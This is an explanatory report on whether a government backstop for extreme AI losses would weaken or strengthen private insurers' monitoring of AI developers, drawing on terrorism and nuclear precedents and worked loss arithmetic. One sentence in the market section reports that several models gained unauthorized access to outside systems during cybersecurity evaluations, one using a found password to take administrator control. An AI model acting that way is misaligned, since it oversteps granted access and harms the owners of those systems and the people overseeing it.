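# Would a public backstop for AI losses crowd out private insurers' monitoring of developers?

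## How insurers could monitor AI developers, and what a public backstop is

Companies that build AI systems buy insurance partly to cover liability, the money they would owe if their product harmed someone who then sued. Some losses are too large for private insurers, so in a few industries governments have promised to pay part of the losses above a set level, either to the insurers or directly to the liable firms. This promise is called a public backstop. The United States created one for nuclear power in 1957 and another for terrorism in 2002, and Britain created one for terrorism in 1993. Some researchers and insurance firms now propose one for extreme losses caused by AI.

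The proposal matters for safety as well as for money. An insurer that must pay for an accident has a reason to monitor its client, which means finding out how the client works and making it more careful. If the state covers the largest losses, insurers may have less reason to monitor. But they may also enter a market that most of them now avoid, and start monitoring companies that no insurer watches closely today.

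### A layered policy

Suppose an AI developer, a company that trains large models, buys $1 billion of liability cover. (All figures in this example are invented.) The developer bears the first $50 million of any loss itself. The insurer does not want to hold all the rest, so it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Once the insurer has paid $50 million, a reinsurer pays the next $150 million. The state shares losses above that through a public scheme. The scheme has a deductible of $200 million, which the insurer and its reinsurer must bear before the state pays anything, and a co-pay share of 20 percent, which the insurer owes on everything above the deductible.

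Now one of the developer's models fails and causes $650 million of damage. Stacked with the highest layer at the top, the bill looks like this:

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million to $650 million | The state (80 percent) and the insurer (20 percent) | $320 million and $80 million |
| $100 million to $250 million | The reinsurer | $150 million |
| $50 million to $100 million | The insurer | $50 million |
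| The first $50 million | The developer | $50 million |

A layer's attachment point is the size of loss at which it begins to pay. The reinsurance attaches at $100 million and the public layer at $250 million. The insurer ends up paying $130 million, compared with $450 million without the public layer.

Past the public attachment point, each further dollar of damage costs the insurer 20 cents and the developer nothing, until the policy runs out at $1.05 billion. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. It can affect both companies here, because the insurer bears part of the developer's losses and the state bears part of the insurer's.

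That arithmetic assumes the insurer would have sold a $1 billion policy even without the backstop. If it would have offered only $50 million, the backstop raises its own potential loss from $50 million to $130 million, giving it more reason to prevent an accident. Much of the disagreement about AI backstops is over which of these two assumptions is realistic.

### What insurers can do besides pay

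Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives two commercial reasons why insurers do safety work. Lower risk lets them charge less and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, preventing accidents reduces the claims they have to pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, though the research behind the article predates that job.

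Before an insurer sells a policy, its underwriters, the staff who decide which risks to accept, can turn an applicant away or make it answer questions. They can then charge riskier applicants more. Pricing AI risk is hard because insurers normally rely on past claims, and the technology changes faster than claims come in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan by 37 authors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, proposes that underwriters use scores from performance tests in place of the missing claims history. Premiums based only on a company's size and the scale of its deployments still make rapid expansion more expensive, as Trout points out, but they do not reward a company for being careful.

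An insurer can also write safety conditions into the policy and refuse to pay a client that breaks them. AIUC makes its cover conditional on a certificate under a standard for AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. Insurers can go further by inspecting and testing the system themselves. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. Testers can also attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). Trout observes that red-teaming is cheap compared with anything insurers could do to a nuclear plant when nuclear power was new.

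Pooled loss data and safety research are different because they are useful mainly when insurers act together. No single insurer sees enough AI accidents to estimate how often they happen, so Trout and colleagues want a shared database of incidents. They cite the Closed Claims Project in medicine, which used pooled malpractice claims to develop practice recommendations that helped reduce deaths. AI companies also do too little safety research, because each pays the full cost of its own research while its competitors share the benefit. An insurer that covered most of the industry would keep more of that benefit, just as the insurer of a whole street gains when one house becomes less likely to set fire to the next.

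Fire and car insurance are the usual precedents, and both appear in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments nearly always adopt its model codes because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them and set prices accordingly. Car insurers later funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (1959), whose crash-test ratings have long influenced how carmakers design vehicles. These cases are encouraging, but insurers could learn from thousands of ordinary fires and crashes, while a backstop for AI would concern accidents that are rare or have never happened.

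### Whose insurer?

An insurer can set terms only for its own client, and Trout and colleagues describe three kinds of client for AI cover. Some firms train the underlying models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Others build agents, often on top of someone else's model. The largest group uses these products in its own business. Only insurers that cover the model developers can ask directly for changes in how a model is trained, tested or released.

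If a hospital uses an AI system to draft diagnoses, its insurer can insist that a doctor review every draft or that the hospital switch to another product. But the insurer has no access to the developer's training process or pre-release tests. It could hope that customers will pass the pressure on to the developer, but customers have little leverage because a few providers dominate the market. According to the figure Trout and colleagues use, three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, and CSIS reports that even large companies accept contract terms from these providers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

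Those terms also determine who bears the losses. OpenAI's standard business contract caps what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other providers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where the big providers agree to cover claims against their customers. The business that used the model, and its insurer, can therefore bear most of the cost of a wrongful death or a discriminatory hiring decision, even if the defect was in the model. An insurer that pays such a claim will often inherit its client's right to sue the developer, subject to the same cap.

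The insurers of deploying businesses also face the worst accumulation risk, the danger that one event causes losses under many policies at once. Insurers rely on most of their clients not having accidents at the same time. A flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims from unrelated companies in the same month. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions, and they single out this concentration on a few models as the clearest new problem for insurers. Hallucinated answers and models whose accuracy decays over time, by contrast, already have insurers willing to say publicly that they cover them. (The comparison rests on what insurers say in public, which can differ from what a signed contract would pay.)

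The insurers most exposed to a model's failure are mostly not the ones that could inspect it. A backstop for the policies of deploying businesses would reduce the accumulation risk but affect developers only indirectly. A backstop for developers' own policies would cover fewer clients, but it would change the incentives of the insurers best placed to monitor developers.

### What counts as crowding out

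A public scheme crowds out private cover or monitoring that would have existed without the scheme but does not exist with it. It crowds in private cover or monitoring that exists only because the scheme limits what insurers can lose. The evidence for either is easy to misread because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A thin private market alongside a public scheme does not by itself prove crowding out. The market for catastrophic AI cover, for example, is already very thin without an AI backstop.

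The effect of a backstop depends on how the private market would have developed without one, and informed people disagree about that. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer individual businesses billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if the industry builds shared data, standards and testing. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose argument CSIS discusses, also expect a dedicated market to develop, and regard worries about insurability as exaggerated or unwarranted. If they are right, a backstop enacted too early or set at too low a threshold could displace a valuable private market before it develops. This risk is smaller for the most extreme losses, for which even Trout and colleagues look beyond ordinary insurance to special institutions that might include government backstops.

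It also matters whether the scheme displaces capacity, knowledge, or safety conditions. Capacity is the amount of money that private insurers and reinsurers are willing to put at risk. Knowledge consists of trained underwriters, loss data, and models of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Safety conditions are the demands that insurers make of developers and enforce.

Private capacity, insurers' knowledge of their clients, and the safety conditions they impose can move in different directions. A backstop might draw in billions of dollars of private capacity from insurers who never inspect a lab, because a generous public layer makes inspection unnecessary. Cyber insurance grew into a market worth billions of dollars a year, yet according to critics cited by CSIS, insurers could not see inside their clients' security and made only shallow demands. An insurer might also know a great deal about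 a client and use that knowledge only to set the price. A small insurer with little money at stake might impose demanding conditions because its clients want the certificate that comes with the policy. A study showing that a public scheme left private capacity intact therefore doesn't show what happened to insurers' knowledge or safety conditions, which are most of the reason for wanting insurers involved with AI developers.

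### The market in late 2026

Most large insurers are arranging to cover less AI risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three templates available for excluding generative AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions. It cites an April report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG have all filed. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

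Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but does not require it to. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Still, Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most policyholders had not checked their policies.

Where no exclusion applies, the cover is often silent, meaning that an older policy neither includes nor excludes AI and nobody has charged a premium for the risk. Trout and colleagues believe that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The wording can leave even insurers unsure which policy applies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report in which the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four ways AI could cause a loss, from a deepfake payment fraud to an outage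 at a major AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies, but did not match the losses to the policies. Silent cover puts insurers' money at risk but gives them little reason to monitor developers, because they have not acknowledged the exposure.

A small specialist market instead covers AI explicitly. Armilla, backed by two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, insures against errors and underperformance up to $25 million per client. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Safety conditions and testing are most visible in this part of the market, but the amounts covered are small compared with the claims developers already face.

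The developers have more cover than that, but not much relative to their exposure. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic disclosed when it filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026 that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement is five times the cover reported for OpenAI, even though the dispute was far from a catastrophe.

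Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that Anthropic also told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic believes a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the supply of insurance, because people who sell insurance agree. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for the model providers.

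The same prospectus contains information that a monitoring insurer would want. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that four of the company's models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and that one of them used a password it had found to take administrator control.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the client it insures. A captive can buy reinsurance, but the developer still bears any losses that aren't reinsured, and Trout objects that a captive has too little independence to act as a check on its parent. A mutual, which several developers would own together, might be more independent. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards and review members' incidents.

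### Has any government created an AI backstop?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a public backstop for AI losses, and no bill to create one appears to be before the US Congress. In September, CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare a layered scheme and introduce it in stages. The year's most comprehensive federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, takes a different approach to monitoring. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June, and it would require large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would report on them every six months. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests the more modest step of having the federal government make insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

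China has come closest to a public backstop for AI losses. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national system of risk reserves to support specialized insurance in priority technologies, including AI, with three regions as pilot zones. Their stated aim is to speed up adoption. The guidelines are for building up an insurance market, and CSIS does not describe any state commitment in them to pay AI losses above a fixed level.

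Existing schemes might also pay for some AI disasters because their wording happens to cover them. The US terrorism program applies to cyberattacks that the government certifies as acts of terrorism, and its British counterpart has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018. An attack that terrorists carried out with AI could qualify under either, but losses from a model that failed by itself or escaped its developer's control presumably would not.

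American policy on liability is unsettled. This matters for monitoring because a developer that cannot lose in court has little need for liability insurance, and its insurer has little to monitor. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that officials on the president's AI task force wanted to ease liability so that companies would disclose more.

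## The case that a backstop would weaken private monitoring

The argument against a public backstop is that it would weaken insurers' incentive to monitor developers. If the state pays most of a very large loss, the insurer saves less by preventing it and has less reason to employ the experts that monitoring requires. Free public cover also takes business from private reinsurers, who might have pressed insurers to be more careful. Companies have little reason to collect data on a risk that nobody has to price, and if they expect the public scheme to last, they won't develop a private one.

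Nobody appears to have made this whole argument about AI. Most of it comes from critics of the US terrorism program, such as the economists Jaffee and Russell in *Terrorism Insurance* (2007) and the law professor Rhee in *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2013), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. The nearest equivalent for AI is a footnote by Trout and colleagues, who call the terrorism program "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. They still favor a layer of government coverage for AI catastrophes. So does CSIS, which repeats their warning and wants federal money to cover only losses beyond the industry's own capital, so that insurers and developers keep a financial stake in preventing them.

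### What the insurer saves by preventing a disaster

Call the loss L, the deductible D and the co-pay share c. On any loss larger than the deductible, the insurer pays

D + c(L − D)

which is the whole deductible plus a share of everything above it. If monitoring lowers the yearly probability of the loss by Δp, it saves the insurer Δp times that amount in an average year. An insurer that looks only at average costs will monitor if the work costs less than it saves.

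Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI accident would cause $10 billion of damage, and that under the backstop the insurer has a $1 billion deductible and a 20 percent co-pay. The insurer would pay $1 billion plus 20 percent of the remaining $9 billion, or $2.8 billion. Now suppose that inspecting the developer and testing its models would lower the annual chance of the accident from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. That reduction is worth $20 million a year to an insurer that bears the whole loss, but only $5.6 million to one with the backstop. If this monitoring costs $10 million a year, the insurer with the backstop would spend more on it than it saves, so it drops the monitoring.

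The program would still prevent as much damage, but $14.4 million of the average yearly saving would go to the state, which pays for none of the monitoring. The program would now have to cut the probability by about 0.36 percentage points, up from 0.1, to be worth $10 million to the insurer.

The insurer's share also shrinks as the loss grows. With the same deductible and co-pay share, it pays 60 percent of a $2 billion loss, 28 percent of a $10 billion loss and less than 22 percent of a $50 billion loss. This could shift the insurer's efforts toward preventing smaller accidents, which is bad for anyone who hopes insurers will guard against AI catastrophes in particular. Suppose another program cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by a full percentage point, which is worth $10 million to the insurer with or without the backstop. Without the backstop, the insurer would prefer the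 program that targets the $10 billion accident. With the backstop, that program is worth only $5.6 million, so an insurer that can afford only one will choose the program that targets the smaller accident.

The formula probably understates the effect on an insurer that a $10 billion loss could ruin. Jaffee and Russell note that bankruptcy has costs beyond the loss itself, so this insurer might pay more than the average saving to make ruin less likely. A backstop also removes much of that extra incentive.

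### Expertise is a fixed cost

Monitoring a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) takes engineers who can test its models and analysts who can work out how a catastrophe might unfold. An insurer has to pay most of these people whether it covers one developer or ten.

Suppose the team costs $30 million a year and reduces risk by the same amount at every developer it monitors. If the insurer bears the full $10 billion for each developer, two clients are enough to justify the team. Under the backstop, it needs six. Trout and colleagues point out that this kind of cover inherently has few customers, so an insurer may never find six. A backstop that cuts the value of monitoring by 72 percent could therefore end it entirely, because the insurer needs the whole team to inspect even one developer.

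Even without a backstop, insurers have reasons to limit how much they monitor and advise developers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, lists several. Monitoring is expensive, and so is causal risk modeling, which estimates the chance of an accident from the ways a system can fail instead of from past claims. Rivals can copy an insurer's safety advice without paying for it, clients may resent the advice, and the insurer may face liability for giving it. The paper still predicts that insurers will do all this work for heavy-tailed risks, where rare and enormous losses make up much of the expected cost.

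But optimism about private monitoring seems to depend on insurers bearing extreme losses themselves. A backstop takes most of those losses off their books, and the ordinary reasons for not monitoring return.

A backstop could weaken monitoring more if it arrives before insurers have the staff and tools to monitor. Test scores, safety standards and loss data are each more useful when the others exist, which Trout and colleagues describe as a cold-start problem. A safety test tells an underwriter more if there is an accepted standard to test against and a record of which scores went with which losses, so nobody wants to build the first piece alone. Insurers that already had trained staff might keep monitoring out of habit after a backstop arrived. In AI, most of the staff and tools don't exist yet, and a slightly lower expected return might be enough to stop insurers from investing in them.

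### Competing with free reinsurance

The firms that left the terrorism market after September 11 were mainly reinsurers. According to Jaffee and Russell, no American insurer that sold directly to businesses lost more than $1 billion in the attacks, while Lloyd's, Munich Re and Swiss Re together lost about $8 billion. Most reinsurers then dropped terrorism from the contracts that came up for renewal in January 2002. Rhee explains that insurers that could no longer pass on the risk felt compelled to exclude it from their own policies.

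Reinsurers could use the same power to demand safety from AI companies. Trout and colleagues want them to push insurers to make certain standards a minimum requirement for cover, and to ask for a forensic report before anyone settles a major claim. An insurer that needs the reinsurer's money has to comply, but it wouldn't have to if the state provided the money without such conditions.

Private reinsurers would also struggle to compete on price. Unlike a private reinsurer, the US government collects no premium for its terrorism cover and builds up no reserve before an attack. Afterwards, the Treasury can recover some or all of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial policies. Rhee describes the surcharge as a percentage of each policy's premium. But it doesn't depend on how carefully an insurer chose its clients before the attack.

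Free cover is worth most to whoever faces the most risk. Jaffee and Russell cite Insurance Services Office estimates for 2005 that the subsidy was 30 percent of the terrorism premium in the highest-risk places, such as New York and Chicago, 5 percent in a middle group of cities, and zero in the rest of the country. An unpriced AI backstop would presumably give its largest subsidy to the insurer of the most dangerous developer.

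Jaffee and Russell conclude that government terrorism insurance raises the damage a country should expect from attacks. A building owner who pays a risk-based premium, or who can't get insurance, has a reason to build somewhere safer and to protect the building. Government programs tend not to price by risk, so they remove part of that reason. Jaffee and Russell don't measure this effect, though, and an AI developer has less freedom than a builder to move away from its risk.

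A government could charge for its cover. The European terrorism schemes of the time did, because European Union rules would have treated free reinsurance as an illegal subsidy, but their prices didn't reflect each client's risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory state scheme for AI with fees based on each developer's risk. The state would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. If this worked, the fees would give developers back some of the incentive that free cover removes, but they would not give private insurers a reason to inspect developers.

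### Who would collect the data?

Underwriters have little use for a model of a risk they cover for free, and terrorism before 2001 is a good example. American insurers included it in most commercial property policies at no extra charge. They thought of terrorist attacks as small events and didn't treat terrorism as an extraordinary risk in their pricing models, although Rhee quotes Swiss Re warning in 1993 that a single bomb could kill thousands of people and cause billions of dollars in damage.

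The United States had no terrorism backstop in those years, so the example shows only that insurers neglect risks they don't charge for. The argument applies this to AI by adding that a public backstop would let insurers cover risks without charging for them. An insurer that will never pay more than a fifth of the damage above $1 billion doesn't need a good estimate of how often $50 billion accidents happen.

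On the other hand, a public scheme can produce information itself. Carpenter credits the terrorism program with giving private insurers information about potential losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores from classified tests of AI models, such as whether a model helps people build biological weapons, which no private evaluator could produce. Jaffee and Russell were skeptical of the same idea for terrorism. They thought governments probably knew more than companies about the likelihood of an attack, but would be unlikely to let anyone use classified intelligence to set premiums. Summary scores for a model might be easier to release than intelligence about a terrorist plot, since they need not reveal how the government got them.

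### A temporary scheme that lasts

Congress meant the terrorism program to be temporary. The original law was to expire at the end of 2005, by which time the industry was supposed to have developed a private market. Congress extended it in 2005 and again in 2007, and it is still in force.

Jaffee and Russell think that permanent subsidized reinsurance "removes all incentives" for private companies to find other ways to spread the risk. A private alternative takes years to build and pays off only if customers need it. Investors who expect Congress to keep renewing free federal reinsurance will put their money elsewhere. Rhee quotes a government finding that by 2013 there had been "little development or movement" toward a private system that could absorb terrorism losses without government support. Rhee adds that insurers had every reason to lobby for renewal.

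The risk may have been too big for private companies even without the program, and studies have tried to distinguish this from crowding out. Jaffee and Russell have some evidence that private money was available. Nine new insurers had set up in Bermuda by March 2002, some within weeks of the attacks, and Congress didn't create the program until that November. It is unclear how much of their capital would have gone into terrorism cover.

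They would prefer that the government instead lend insurers money at a market rate after a disaster, much as central banks lend to commercial banks. The insurer would have time to rebuild its capital, but it would eventually bear the loss, so it would still want to prevent it.

Catastrophe bonds are one private product that might develop for AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor bonds that pay investors a high yield and absorb losses if a predefined disaster happens. Trout and colleagues doubt that these bonds could cover much of the risk. Such cover is expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance, and catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Developers also know far more about their own models than investors do, so someone would have to do a costly risk assessment before a bond could sell.

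That last difficulty is an advantage for monitoring, because bond investors would pay, through the bond's price, for an outside assessment of the AI developer. A developer with free public cover for the same losses would have no reason to issue the bond or submit to the assessment.

### Would a private AI market develop anyway?

A backstop can only crowd out a market that would otherwise have existed. The best-known forecast of a market for AI insurance is in Abraham and Sharkey's *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They point out that many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that "tiny bits" of explicit AI insurance are on sale. They argue that cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone, began in the same way. Their draft dates from November 2025, two months before standard wording for excluding generative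 AI became available, and they kept the forecast in the published version. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also thinks AI liability may follow the path of cyber insurance as claims and lawsuits accumulate.

If they are right, insurers would be putting up their own money and gaining experience with AI claims, and some could make demands of developers. A backstop could displace this. CSIS replies that its proposed backstop would never be triggered in that case and so "would cost nothing." This is true of payouts, but it doesn't answer the crowding-out argument. The insurer in the example above decides every year whether to spend $10 million on monitoring, and the state's promise reduces the value of that monitoring even in years without an accident, so a backstop could discourage monitoring for decades without paying a claim.

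The cyber precedent can also be read less optimistically. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that cyber insurance is not maturing fast enough and needs federal reinsurance. It says that insurers can't diversify the risk, and that rising premiums and shrinking cover have driven some companies to insure themselves or go without. So after more than two decades of growth, people still disagree about whether the private cyber market works for the largest losses.

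CSIS has its own doubts about the comparison with cyber insurance. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to develop, which is a long time given how fast companies are adopting AI. Cyber insurers also face less accumulation risk than AI insurers would, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to every other company running the same software.

Abraham and Sharkey could therefore be right about ordinary AI claims while private insurers still refuse to cover catastrophes. They recommend treating different kinds of AI liability separately, since some, such as bodily injury, may not raise the same problems as others. How much private coverage a backstop displaces would then depend mostly on its attachment point. A public layer attaching at $1 billion would cut into the multibillion-dollar policies that Trout and colleagues hope for by 2030, while one attaching at $50 billion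 would not affect them.

### Where the argument is weaker

The insurer still pays every dollar of loss below the backstop's deductible, and deductibles can be very large. Jaffee and Russell report that American insurers' terrorism deductibles totaled about $36.4 billion for 2007, slightly more than the $35.6 billion that the September 11 attacks had cost insurers. AIG's deductible in 2006 was $3.3 billion, four times what it had lost in the attacks. The two economists therefore think a subsidy is worth debating only for losses above roughly $40 billion, where they accept that some government support may be justified.

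The industry-wide total is less reassuring for AI. Each insurer has its own deductible, and losses from a catastrophe at one developer could fall mostly on the one or two insurers covering that developer. Those insurers might exceed their deductibles even if the industry's total losses were far below $36 billion.

An insurer may still fund monitoring that prevents large accidents if it also prevents small ones. The $10 million program in the earlier example saves the insurer only $5.6 million under the backstop. If the same tests also cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, the insurer saves another $5 million, because that loss falls entirely below the deductible. The total saving of $10.6 million exceeds the program's cost, so the insurer keeps it. The savings combine this way only if the two accidents have a common cause. Better access controls might prevent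 both a small data theft and the theft of a whole model, but a test for bioweapons knowledge does not prevent wrongful refunds.

Public money may cover some AI losses even without a formal backstop. Trout and colleagues argue that a government can't credibly promise never to rescue a critical industry or help disaster victims. If insurers and developers expect a rescue, they already take less care than the formula predicts for an insurer that bears the whole loss. An explicit scheme would then remove less of their incentive to take care than it seems to, and the government could at least ask for safety requirements in return.

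The most doubtful assumption is that, without a backstop, the insurer would have covered the entire $10 billion alone. If it would have capped its policy at $2.8 billion, it could lose the same amount with or without the backstop. If the cap were lower, the backstop would increase its potential loss. On a $50 million policy, the largest that specialist AI insurers now advertise, the monitoring program would save the insurer $100,000 a year but cost $10 million.

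## The case that a backstop would bring insurers in

An insurer with a $50 million policy on a frontier developer has almost no financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident, and an insurer that excludes AI has none. Supporters of a backstop expect that without one, private insurers will keep excluding AI or selling very little cover, because they can't tell how many of their policies a single failure would hit. If the state took part of the worst losses, insurers could sell much larger policies and would then have enough of their own money at stake to make monitoring worthwhile.

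Insurers grew less wary of earlier new technologies as they gained experience with them. But experience won't remove accumulation risk, the risk of many claims at once, because so many businesses rely on the same few AI models.

### When clients share a model

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of claiming the full amount. (These figures are invented.) The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, costing $1 billion. If the accidents have nothing to do with each other, the number of claims will rarely be far from 100. With n clients and a yearly chance p of a claim, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

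√(np(1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 claims

So $1.3 billion would cover the claims in all but a few years in a thousand. With four times as many clients, average annual claims would quadruple but their standard deviation would only double. Pooling more clients therefore reduces the spare capital an insurer needs per policy.

Now suppose that every claim comes from a flaw in one model that all the clients use, and that such a flaw appears once a century on average. Each client still has a 1 percent chance of a claim each year, and the average cost is still $1 billion a year. But the insurer pays nothing in a typical year and $100 billion in the year the model fails. That loss grows in proportion to the number of clients. CSIS describes such a pool as "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones."

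Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Leung and colleagues checked several AI risks against six conditions that private insurance normally needs. Hallucinated answers met all six, but the failure of a widely shared model violated three: losses don't happen independently, the maximum loss has no clear bound, and no price would suit both insurer and client. None of the products they examined publicly offers cover for this kind of accumulated loss.

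Trout and colleagues also cite two causes other than shared models. They say that three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on, and that a single court ruling could expand liability for thousands of businesses at once. Their mild example of a shared flaw is a 2025 change by OpenAI that made its GPT-4o model more flattering. OpenAI reversed the change a week later, after users found that it reinforced people's delusions.

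The risk may also be smaller than it looks. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup with a rival provider, and companies replace so much of the technology every few months that flaws tend not to last. Trout and colleagues know of no shared vulnerability that has yet caused a major loss. But they also say that AI agents often fail by continuing to run and producing wrong answers that look right, and a backup helps less with those failures than when a model stops working.

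For now, insurers limit accumulation by excluding failures at the model providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call these tools blunt but effective, and advise insurers to keep excluding such failures until insurers can model them. An insurer that excludes them still has to do some monitoring, because it needs the client's logs to determine whether the model or the client's own engineering was at fault, but the exclusion gives it no reason to care whether the model is safe.

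### How much would the insurer have covered anyway?

In the earlier example, a monitoring program cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. The program was worth $20 million a year to an insurer that covered the whole loss, and $5.6 million a year to an insurer with the backstop, which would pay $2.8 billion of the loss.

Suppose instead that, without a backstop, the insurer would sell the developer only $0.5 billion of cover. The monitoring is then worth 0.2 percent of $0.5 billion, or $1 million a year. If the insurer would cover the full $10 billion with a backstop, the value rises to $5.6 million. A program that costs $4 million a year would go ahead only with the backstop.

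| Cover sold without a backstop | Yearly value of monitoring without it | Yearly value with it | Would the insurer fund a $4 million program? | Would it fund a $10 million program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.6 million | Only with the backstop | No |
| $0.5 billion | $1 million | $5.6 million | Only with the backstop | No |
| $2.8 billion | $5.6 million | $5.6 million | Either way | No |
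| $10 billion | $20 million | $5.6 million | Either way | Only without the backstop |

The same backstop therefore adds monitoring here only if private cover would otherwise have stayed below $2.8 billion, and reduces it if cover would have grown beyond that. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is far below that level, and would make the monitoring worth only $600,000 a year. Judged by today's market, the supporters seem to be right. But a backstop could last for decades, and if private cover for developers would have passed $2.8 billion in that time, a backstop enacted now would increase monitoring at first and reduce it later.

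The comparison also assumes that an insurer unwilling to lose more than $0.5 billion would agree to lose $2.8 billion. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument, because a policy limit already caps an insurer's loss on one client without the state's help.

The backstop makes the larger policy more profitable. Suppose developers pay $2 million a year for each $100 million of cover. A $0.5 billion policy earns the insurer $10 million and puts $500 million of its money at risk. A $10 billion policy earns $200 million and puts $2.8 billion at risk, so the insurer earns about 3.6 times as much for each dollar it could lose. The return is higher because the insurer also collects premiums on the $7.2 billion of losses that the state would pay. Competition would probably lead insurers to pass some of this gain on to developers as lower prices, but the subsidy that critics dislike would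 still attract them.

Some insurers might still refuse, for example because they lack the capital. A $0.5 billion policy would then run out before reaching the $1 billion deductible, and the backstop would change nothing. Congress dealt with reluctant insurers in the terrorism program by requiring them to offer the cover, as Hubbard and Deal (2004) explain in *The Economic Effects of Federal Participation in Terrorism Risk*. An AI law could do the same, but insurers could respond by leaving that line of business.

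An insurer's gain from monitoring also depends on the size of the private layer. CSIS describes a version, which it credits to Trout and colleagues, in which private cover bears roughly the first $500 million and AI companies jointly fund a further layer in the low tens of billions. An insurer holding that first layer would gain $1 million a year from the monitoring in the example, ten times the gain on a $50 million policy but still too little to pay for the $4 million program. Any further incentive would have to come from the companies funding the next layer.

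### Who is making the argument?

Trout and colleagues' paper, published in July 2026, makes the fullest case that a backstop would bring insurers into covering AI losses. They expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. They place AI-enabled bioterrorism and the loss of human control over an AI system in the higher range. Losses of that size could far exceed everything else an insurer covers, so each new policy would increase the insurer's risk of ruin by more than the premium could compensate for. They argue that a backstop would give insurers "the confidence to shoulder more catastrophic risk than they otherwise would."

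They call this part of their paper preliminary, and their evidence for that confidence comes from nuclear power and terrorism insurance. It doesn't show how AI insurers would respond, or whether they would spend anything on monitoring after entering the market.

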